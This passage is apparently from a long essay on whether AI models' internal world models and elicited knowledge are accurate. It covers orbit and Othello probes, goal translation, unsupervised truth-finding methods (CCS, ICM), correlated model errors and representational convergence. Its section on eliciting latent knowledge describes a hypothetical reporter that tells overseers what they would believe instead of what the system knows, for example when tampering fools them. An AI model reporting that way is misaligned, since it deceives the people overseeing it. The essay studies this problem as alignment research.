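The researchers checked whether these predictions rested on anything like Newton's law by testing the network's inductive bias, the kind of pattern a learning system tends to assume when it extrapolates from little data. Someone who already thinks in terms of masses and distances needs only a few measured forces to work out the rest. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system and trained it to predict the others, but its predictions were poor.

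They then trained the network to predict the size of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems. For each of five samples, a program searched for the formula that best summarised the network's predictions. Newton's law should have appeared five times, but each sample gave a different formula:

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
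| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

In three of these formulas, gravity does not depend on distance. The search program recovered Newton's law in every sample when the researchers applied it to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the program did not cause these errors.

That comparison is a little unfair to the network, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which nobody could work out from the positions alone. The mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit in these simulations. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which are much easier to infer from the bodies' motions. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was simpler but still nothing like Newton's law.

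### Same board, same answer

The force test concerns one quantity. Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which repeats the exercise with many invented quantities. For Othello it works as follows:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that any two games that reach the same board get the same label.
2. Train the network further on 100 labelled examples.
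3. Record what it predicts for other games.
4. Start again with new random labels, until there are 100 versions of the network.

The researchers measure two things across all the versions. A network respects states if it gives the same prediction for two games that lead to the same board. It distinguishes states if it often gives different predictions for games that lead to different boards. Both measures are needed because a network that always predicted 1 would respect states perfectly but distinguish none. The researchers don't mark the predictions right or wrong, because there is more than one reasonable way to extrapolate from the labels.

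On each measure, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games gave a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them. The same transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore did not improve the first score, and it made the network more likely to treat different boards alike.

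A plausible explanation from Vafa and colleagues is that two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, so a network that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to tell them apart. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct whole boards, it often put tiles in the wrong places but got the set of legal moves right.

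A network like this has a coarse picture of the game that is accurate in one respect, much as Mercator's map is accurate about angles. Training on Othello games also helped with some new tasks. After further training, the transformer was 95.6% accurate at judging which colour had more tiles, compared with 75.4% for one that had never been trained on games. So it had learned something useful about the board, even though the random labels did not reveal this.

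### How a short memory produced forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin like a separate word. At the start of training, the network's representations of two neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates from the trained network's representations with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. Without a good representation of position, a network can hardly work out the distances on which gravity depends.

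They built simpler networks for one planet and a fixed sun, supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors to the past positions during training. Without those added errors, a network's mistakes accumulate when it predicts many steps ahead, until the planet's predicted path falls into the sun or flies off into space. With both changes, the networks predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

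The researchers then varied the context length, the number of past positions a network can use. They probed for the shape and orientation of the ellipse, which a Keplerian would calculate, and for the force, which a Newtonian would.

| Quantity the probe looked for | R² with 100 past positions | R² with 2 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
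| Gravitational force | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

They concluded that a network given a long context fits an ellipse to the whole path and continues the curve, while a network given a short context calculates forces.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because gravity determines a planet's acceleration from where it is now. If the time step is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

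Suppose a planet circles its sun at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1. It was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step ago and is now at (1, 0), and each time step is 0.2. Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which puts it at (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places. Two positions are enough because every sun in the simulation had the same mass, so the network didn't have to estimate it.

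The evidence comes from probes, which show what a simple function can read from the activations but not what the network uses. The contrast is also less sharp than the labels "Kepler" and "Newton" suggest, because the R² for the other theory's quantities is still about 0.9.

### Kepler or Newton?

Suppose that one network fits ellipses, another calculates forces, and both predict the same orbits. Any score that depends only on predicted positions would rate their models as equally accurate. For a single planet and its sun, the two models don't conflict, because Newton's law implies that the orbit is an ellipse. But if a second large planet passed nearby, the first planet would leave its ellipse. One could use Newton's law to calculate the new path, while continuing the old ellipse would give the wrong one.

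So the second network would have the more accurate model of what happens when conditions change, if it applied Newton's law to new cases. Liu and colleagues speculate that it would. But on the orbits in their experiment, longer contexts gave smaller errors, because a curve fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. As with flat maps, which network is more accurate depends on what its model should get right.

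Newton's theory is itself an approximation, which complicates the argument a realist might still make that Newton's model is closer to the truth because forces make planets move. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and Newton's theory leaves about 43 arcseconds of this rotation per century unexplained, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounts for the difference, and it doesn't treat gravity as a force. If Einstein was right, a network that doesn't represent gravitational force needn't be leaving out anything that exists, though it would lack a quantity that is extremely useful for prediction in a wide range of cases.

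This difficulty can remain even in a simulation, where the researchers write the laws. Liu and colleagues produced their orbits by calculating the pull of gravity step by step, but Vafa and colleagues solved Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time without using forces. A network trained on the second set of orbits that fitted ellipses would arguably have matched the process behind its data more closely than one that calculated forces, yet it could have failed a test for Newtonian mechanics.

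A system can also have the right quantities and still predict poorly. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems that received two images of a swinging pendulum and had to predict its next 20 seconds. One predicted the features of each successive image, and its typical error in the pendulum's angle was about 50°. The other estimated the pendulum's position and speed from the images, then moved it forward with equations of motion that it had partly learned, and had a typical error of about 13°. But the researchers also found that a system can get better at reporting a physical quantity without its predictions becoming more reliable over long periods. Physical knowledge helps most when the system uses it to generate the prediction, and Li and colleagues' causal condition tests whether it does.

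### Somebody has to supply the model

All these tests compare a network with a world model that the researchers supplied. Someone fitting a probe has to decide what it should look for, and someone using the inductive bias probe has to specify which inputs count as the same state. Liu et al. and Vafa et al. both acknowledge this limitation. A network that fails a test doesn't match the supplied model, but it may match another. For example, the Othello network's mistakes looked less arbitrary once the researchers compared them with sets of legal moves as well as with whole boards.

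A pass also shows only that the network agrees with the researchers in the respects tested. If they are wrong about the world in those respects, so is the network. Suppose astronomers in 1850 had examined a network that predicted Mercury's orbit perfectly but contained no Newtonian forces. They would have faulted its internal model, though it might have been more accurate than theirs in this respect. They could have discovered this by observing Mercury. The model that researchers supply is a hypothesis, and they can test it against the world just as they test the network.

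### When the old concepts no longer fit

A more accurate model may divide the world differently from the model it replaces, and someone then has to translate between them. AI researchers first took up this problem when studying goals. A system's goal usually refers to things in its model of the world, and the system may later adopt a better model that doesn't contain them. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. One of his examples is a system that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the system adopts a quantum model in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, it is unclear what its goal requires.

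De Blanc proposed a way to translate goals, and tried it on a very small example. A system believes that it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. A computer searched for the translation between the two models that best met two requirements:

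- Translating a location into the other model, taking a step there and translating the result back should give the same place as taking the step directly.
- A location and its translation should look the same to the system.

The best translation from ten searches was:

| Location in the new model | Location in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
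| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The system should therefore go to location 5, as most people would expect. Other goals translate less neatly. If the goal had been to stand at the old location 2, the translation would give the new location 2 full value and the new location 3 about half. The old location 2 is the new location 2 when counting from the left end, but the new location 3 when counting from the right. The old model was wrong about the corridor's length, so there may be no fact about which new location its "location 2" was. De Blanc concedes that his method is improvised and would take too much computation for large models.

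### The diamond in the vault

People face the same problem when they question a system whose model differs from theirs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and the system chooses actions that lead to videos people like. But a video can look fine even if a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent what the thief did.

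The people who own the vault would like to add a reporter, a program that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- A direct translator finds out where the diamond is according to the predictor, and puts that into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator looks for the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault.
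- A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

The reporters disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when people need the reporter most. If the owners make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator will even have an advantage, because it will copy the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would favour the translator, and described how each could fail. One idea is to penalise complicated reporters, because a simulator has to reproduce a person's whole picture of the world, while a translator only has to find a few concepts in the predictor. But if the predictor's model is enormous and uses unfamiliar concepts, the translator may be more complicated than the simulator. Another idea is to train the reporter on answers from experts assisted by AI. The reporter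 could then simulate those experts, and would still go wrong when the predictor represents something they don't understand. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

The distinction between the two reporters makes sense only if the diamond's location doesn't depend on what people believe. If "the diamond is in the vault" were true whenever everyone who saw the video believed it, the reporters would always agree. Someone who thinks all of reality is subjective has trouble explaining why the diamond's owner should care which reporter she gets. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only clear-cut questions like this one, so their example doesn't settle what a reporter should do when a human concept, like the old location 2, has no exact counterpart.

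### Concepts that people lack

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several things people mean by calling an AI system alien. The system may have abilities that exceed ours but that we can recognise, it may have different goals, or it may produce ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they see them. In 2023, Lisa Schut and other researchers extracted concepts of this last kind from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught some of them to four grandmasters. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes these concepts as alien but learnable.

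A person can grasp such a concept without having a word for it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing her by asking whether the concept applies to new cases, such as chess positions she hasn't seen. Her answers can be right or wrong, because the machine's calculations determine which cases the concept applies to.

Other concepts might be impossible to teach. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" only for those that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. Attempts to understand AI systems from the inside depend on the conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to how the systems behave. The chess experiment gives this conjecture only weak support, because the researchers looked specifically for concepts they could teach.

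Davidson argued that people could never have good reason to think that a group had a conceptual scheme nobody can translate. Neural networks may be an exception, at least for single concepts, because researchers can intervene on them. If removing a pattern of activations made a network's weather predictions much worse, researchers would have some evidence that the pattern had tracked something about the weather, even if nobody could say what. They could still score the forecasts, but no reporter could tell them everything the forecasts depended on.

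## Is agreement, within one model or between several, evidence of accuracy?

The owner of the diamond could ask a second AI system whether the diamond is still in the vault. Two answers of yes seem more convincing than one, but how much more depends on how likely the systems are to make the same mistake.

Suppose two AI systems answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 90% of the time whichever answer is correct, and yes and no seem equally likely beforehand. If the systems' errors are independent, both are right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They therefore agree 82% of the time, and an answer they agree on has a 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 98.8% chance of being right. If they always err together, the second answer adds no information and the chance stays at 90%.

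| Chance that one system is wrong when the other is | How often they agree | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 82% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 94.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

The more often two systems with this accuracy agree, the weaker the evidence their agreement gives her. The probability of a theft also depends on how common thefts are. If 1% of vaults have had a theft and both systems report one, the probability of a theft is only 45%, even if their errors are independent.

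The calculation uses agreement between the two systems only as evidence of where the diamond is. If agreement made their answer correct, the last column would be 100% in every row.

Scientists have used agreement between methods with independent errors as evidence of accuracy. In the early 20th century, the French physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a standard amount of gas. The estimates came from very different phenomena, including the jiggling of tiny particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactivity. They roughly agreed, and it was hard to think of a mistake that would have pushed them all towards the same number.

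### Language models share mistakes

Language models are much less independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If 15 models erred independently and each answered only 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a lawyer who didn't already know it couldn't tell which model to believe.

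Hard questions explain part of this, since many models can fail on the same question without influencing one another. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why they choose the same wrong option. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, each with nine wrong options, that all 37 models in a comparison got wrong. If the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one on a question. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 of them did. The answer key might be mistaken in a few of these cases, in which case the models' shared answer was correct.

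### Looking for truth inside a network

Agreement within a single model might be a better sign, because true statements have to be consistent with one another. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this idea to look for truth in a network's activations without telling the network which answers were right. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

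1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the network's activations for both. Subtract the average for all the "yes" statements from one and the average for all the "no" statements from the other, so that the final word matters less.
3. Fit a probe that turns the activations into a probability that each statement is true. Call these p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no".
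4. Adjust the probe to make this penalty as small as possible on average:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the laws of probability require. The second part is small only when at least one of them is close to 0, which rules out a probe that assigns 50% to everything.

| p⁺ ("Yes, cats are mammals") | p⁻ ("No, they aren't") | Penalty |
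|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 |

The second row gets cats wrong and has the same penalty as the first. A probe that is wrong about everything is as consistent as one that is right about everything. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both directions and reported the more accurate one, which requires knowing some of the answers. They also describe a way to choose the direction without answers, using statements joined with "and". Such a statement is true only if both parts are true, so swapping true and false breaks the pattern.

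On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly and corrected for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. The model's activations apparently still contained information about the right answers even when its output followed the wrong examples.

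### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

CCS assumes that few features other than truth satisfy the consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy them. For example, let h be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h satisfies the conditions.

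- The first part of the penalty is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0.
- Either h or 1 − h is 0, so the second part is 0 too.

This probe therefore gets the lowest possible penalty, even though its output doesn't indicate whether cats are mammals. The proof doesn't show that a simple probe can compute the feature from the activations, or that training would find such a probe. So Farquhar and colleagues also tried adding irrelevant features to real questions.

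Farquhar and colleagues gave a language model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, adding the word "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the rest. CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of the probes perfectly distinguished those ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In another experiment, they added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. They acknowledge that these probes may have detected only whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matched the final word of the statement. But they expect a deeper version of the problem in more capable models, because representing what different people believe helps a model predict what people write, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

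Even agreement between two methods of finding truth was misleading. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with a standard technique that finds the main direction in which activations vary and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent, probably because both picked out whatever feature was most prominent, rather than the model's knowledge.

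### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels that a model finds easy to predict from one another. It uses a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. The score of a set of labels D is:

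U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

To calculate P(D), the researchers hide each label in turn, show the model all the others, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives the hidden labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both marked true. The number α sets how much predictability matters relative to contradictions.

Suppose the statements to label are these four:

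- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Logic requires one label in each pair to be true but doesn't determine which one. The labels "false, true, false, true" score well because a model trained on a great deal of human writing predicts that honesty and correct code will be grouped together as harmless. The reverse labels are just as consistent but less predictable to the model.

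Nobody can check every combination of thousands of labels, so ICM builds up a set step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, and let the model label it in light of the labels so far.
3. Repair any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the best score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on.
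5. Repeat from step 2. The search can return to old examples, so it can correct early mistakes.

The researchers then trained a model on the labels and tested it on new examples. Its accuracy, in per cent, was close to that of a model trained on the reference answers:

| Task | Trained on supplied labels | Trained on ICM's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
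| Judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 | not tested |

The supplied labels were reference answers in every task except the third, where one ordinary annotator judged each example. In that task, the model trained without human labels did better than the one trained with them. On the blog posts, five people who tried the task were right only about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it matched an assistant trained with professional human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code, though the judge was another Anthropic model.

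ICM did no better than guessing on a task that the researchers designed to make it fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and didn't tell the model. The model's labels reflected a different standard for poems, and making them more consistent could not reveal the researchers' rule.

### Cheaper methods and harder tests

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) found that much simpler methods work almost as well. Giving the model a few examples with random labels, which showed it what kind of task it faced, closed 53% to 93% of the gap between its unaided accuracy and its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. Using the model's own predictions as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100%. So the model could already do most of the task, and mainly needed to be shown what the task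 was.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a leak in the test on misconceptions. ICM's contradiction check grouped answers to the same question by their correct label. For example, it grouped four false answers (London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg) to a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital. Once the model labelled one of them false, the check forced it to label the others false too. Wen and colleagues had guarded against accidental cheating by repeating their experiments on a file without labels, but that wouldn't remove this leak if the file kept the grouping. Shrivastava and colleagues also couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the published code. In one attempt, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. When they increased the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, the results of training on correct labels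 improved by about ten percentage points, while those of the unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran harder tests, using statements from a fact-checking website that were labelled separately for factual correctness and political leaning, with the two labels unrelated. When they asked for factual correctness, all but one kind of method produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness. The methods were also about as confident about political ideals as about arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues didn't test ICM itself, only the method of feeding predictions back, which takes less compute. ICM might do better, but it is hard to see why it would, since labels based on politics can predict one another very well.

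### Where the accuracy comes from

Consistency can't supply information that the model never had. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) analyse mathematically what it can do. They measure the coherence of a set of answers by the probability the model assigns to the whole set, which is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. They prove that favouring coherent answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy when the model's starting probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produces the correct answers. The theorem covers learning from a few correct labels and many unlabelled questions. The guarantee is only a lower limit on accuracy, so coherent answers can still be wrong.

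This explains the pattern in the experiments fairly well. People who write about school arithmetic are mostly right, so correct sums tend to be predictable for a model trained on their writing. Coherence then lets the model use its answers to questions that are easy for it to help answer the harder ones. If the writing contained a consistent and popular mistake, the same process would spread it.

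So coherence is a useful sign of accuracy when a model's starting beliefs are already well connected to the subject, but it works less well as a definition. If accuracy about film reviews just meant having consistent labels, the probe that detected bananas would be perfectly accurate. A coherence theorist about truth can fairly reply that this set of labels is far too small, and that the banana labels don't cohere with everything else people believe about the reviews. These experiments therefore don't refute the theory. But people formed those other beliefs by reading the reviews, and no search for consistency among the labels could replace that reading.

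### Do different networks converge?

Networks can also agree in how they represent things internally, even when they are trained on different kinds of data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. The paper proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and names the idea after Plato, who thought that the things people perceive are imperfect copies of an ideal reality. On their project page, Huh and colleagues describe images and text as different views of one world, so a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text should end up with similar representations of it.

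Two networks may use different numbers of activations, so researchers can't compare them number by number. Instead, they compare which items have similar activations in each network. Suppose they have 1,000 photographs, each with a caption. For a photograph of a beagle, they find the 10 other photographs with the closest activations in the vision network. Then they find the 10 other captions closest to the beagle's caption in the language network. If 3 of those captions belong to the 10 photographs, the overlap is 30%. The average overlap across all the photographs measures how well the similarities in one network match those in the other. Two unrelated networks would average 10/999, or about 1%. Researchers call this a neighbourhood measure. Global measures compare the similarities between all pairs of the 1,000 items.

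Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger networks can look more alike by chance. One concerns width, the number of activations in a layer. Many global measures depend on how strongly the activations of one network vary together with those of the other. Suppose the networks have d₁ and d₂ activations, all unrelated and on a standard scale, and the researchers use n photographs. The expected total of the squared covariances is:

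d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

With 1,001 photographs, this is 10 for two networks with 100 activations each and 1,000 for two with 1,000 each. The measures adjust for size, but the similarity that arises by chance still grows with width. Depth has a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a good match, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

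To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each photograph had the wrong caption, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they knew what scores chance alone would produce, and they counted only similarity above that level. The apparent convergence on global measures largely disappeared. Agreement about which things are neighbours survived, but agreement about how close they are did not. A vision network and a language network may therefore both place a beagle near a wolf without agreeing on how near. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's pupil, that networks converge only on which things are neighbours.

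Later work supports part of this and complicates the rest. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the neighbourhood measure, and that researchers disagree about what the networks are supposed to be converging to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that neighbourhood and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so their different results don't by themselves show that networks agree about small regions and disagree about the whole.

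### One world or one set of pictures?

Chance is a poor explanation for the agreement about neighbours, since the agreement survived the shuffling. The agreement also isn't empty in the way Newman showed a bare claim about structure to be, because the captions determine which item in one network corresponds to which item in the other.

Shared design could explain some of the agreement between models, because many vision and language models are transformers trained in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with shared characteristics make more of the same mistakes. But it also found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

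Shared data is harder to exclude as an explanation for agreement. A vision model and a language model may have no training files in common, but people produced both the photographs and the text, and they tend to photograph and write about the same things. Suppose a culture believed whales were fish, and drew and described them that way. A network trained on its pictures and another trained on its books might both put whales next to sharks because both had learned the culture's mistake. Shared data and a shared world overlap as explanations, though, since photographs of beagles look alike largely because beagles do.

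The errors that models share suggest that reality doesn't fully explain their agreement. If models converged only because they were getting closer to reality, they would have no reason to share errors. Yet *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that more accurate models are more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong. Part of this could come from the questions, since those that good models get wrong may have one especially tempting wrong answer. But something must make that answer tempting, and a misconception in the training data is an obvious candidate.

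Comparisons with brains might help, because a brain doesn't learn from a collection of web pages. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as a third view of the same reality, alongside images and text. If the factors that make models resemble one another also made them resemble brains, shared computer architecture would be a less likely explanation for the resemblance between models. Shared data would still be a problem, because human brains produced the text that the models learn from.

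Even perfect agreement about neighbours would not show what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose most photographs of wolves contain snow, and some pattern of activations appears both for wolves and for dogs in snow. The pattern might represent wolves, with occasional mistakes, or it might correctly represent "a wolf or a dog in snow". Measures of how activations vary together can't distinguish these two readings. Two networks with the same pattern would agree about every photograph, but on the first reading both would be wrong about the dogs in snow. The paper suggests looking at what a network uses the pattern for in a task.

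### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a theoretical reason to expect convergence, known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the world itself makes some summaries of its details useful to almost any system that has to predict it. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which two systems' concepts must be translatable. A latent is a quantity that a system infers instead of observing directly. It is natural, with respect to two parts of the world, if it meets two conditions:

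- Mediation: once a system knows the latent, one part gives no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: a system can work out the latent from either part alone.

Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 20,000 times, and it has a 60% chance of landing heads on each toss. Each half of the tosses will nearly always show between 59% and 61% heads, so either half reveals the coin's bias almost exactly. Once the bias is known, the first half doesn't help predict the second. These two properties make the bias very nearly a natural latent.

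Now suppose that a second system makes the same predictions about the tosses but thinks in other terms, such as the shape of the coin. Call its latent S. As long as S also mediates between the two parts, it must contain the bias. The proof is short if the conditions hold exactly:

1. By redundancy, the first part determines the bias, and so does the second part.
2. By mediation, once S is known, the two parts are independent of each other.
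3. So once S is known, anything that the first part determines is independent of anything that the second part determines. The bias is both, so it is independent of itself.
4. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value. So once S is known, the bias is fixed.

Someone who knows S can therefore always translate it into the bias. This partly answers Davidson's question about schemes that nobody can translate, and partly addresses the problem of the diamond in the vault. If the diamond's location is a natural latent, any system that predicts the same observations and has a mediating latent must represent the location in some form, though people would still have to find that representation.

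The conditions are demanding, because the systems must already agree in their predictions and divide what they observe into the same parts. Miller's weather words suggest that they might not divide it the same way. The theorem also doesn't cover concepts that aren't natural latents. *Natural Latents* argues that real systems will often use natural latents, because a system with limited capacity needs a compact summary, and one that has to cope with missing data needs a summary it can recover from several places. But it bases this expectation on intuition and doesn't prove it as a theorem.

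A different worry is that an abstraction, or summary, is good only relative to the questions people ask of it, as *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) holds. The bias of a coin is the right summary for predicting long runs of tosses, but someone predicting the next toss would rather know how fast the coin is spinning. Wentworth's supporters can reply that people and machines ask many of the same questions, which is plausible for coins but less obvious for other subjects.

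A natural latent can also be a false claim. Suppose a thousand web pages copy one source's claim that goldfish have a three-second memory. Any one of the pages reveals the original claim, and once a system knows it, the pages give no further information about one another. The claim therefore meets both conditions, and two systems that learned from different pages would agree on it. Both would accurately model what people write about goldfish but be wrong about how long goldfish remember things.

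## What is an accurate answer on matters of taste, value or disputed status?

It is hard to see how everyone could be mistaken in thinking that liquorice is tasty, in the way they could all be mistaken in thinking that goldfish have a three-second memory. Step 3 of the objector's argument, that a model has no single thing to match when the matter is subjective, therefore looks strongest for questions of taste. It may also hold for whether a comment is offensive, which companies now ask AI systems to judge.

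### Disagreement without a mistake

If Bob says that aubergines are tasty and Margaret says that they aren't, they seem to disagree, but neither seems to have made an error, as *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes. By contrast, if two diners agree to leave a 12% tip and then work out different amounts, at least one of them must have made a mistake, as Crispin Wright says in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021).

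Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines such a case as one in which one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He doesn't think that every dispute about taste is like this. Someone who has forgotten what a film star looked like can be mistaken about whether she was prettier than another. But he also sets out a short argument that there are no faultless disagreements at all:

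1. Bob believes that aubergines are tasty, and Margaret believes that they aren't.
2. Suppose they are tasty. Then it isn't true that they aren't, so Margaret believes something untrue.
3. Suppose they aren't tasty. Then Bob believes something untrue.
4. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
5. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

Some realists accept that Bob or Margaret is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which. Kölbel objects that this doesn't explain why people treat disputes about taste so differently from disputes about fact. Two people who disagree about how many others are in the room assume that one of them has miscounted and count again, but they don't look for an error when they disagree about sardines.

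A milder form of realism, defended by Hu (2020) in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, allows that one party to a disagreement may believe something false even though both follow the norms for forming beliefs. Wright once held a similar view, and Davis (2015) argues in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers* that Wright gave it up too soon. The view is plausible for two detectives with misleading evidence, but stranger for Bob and Margaret, who have both tasted plenty of aubergines. Kölbel finds it puzzling how a flawless way of judging could lead someone to the wrong answer about taste.

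### What "tasty" might mean

People who want to keep the disagreement faultless, or to explain why it looks that way, can give four accounts of what Bob says.

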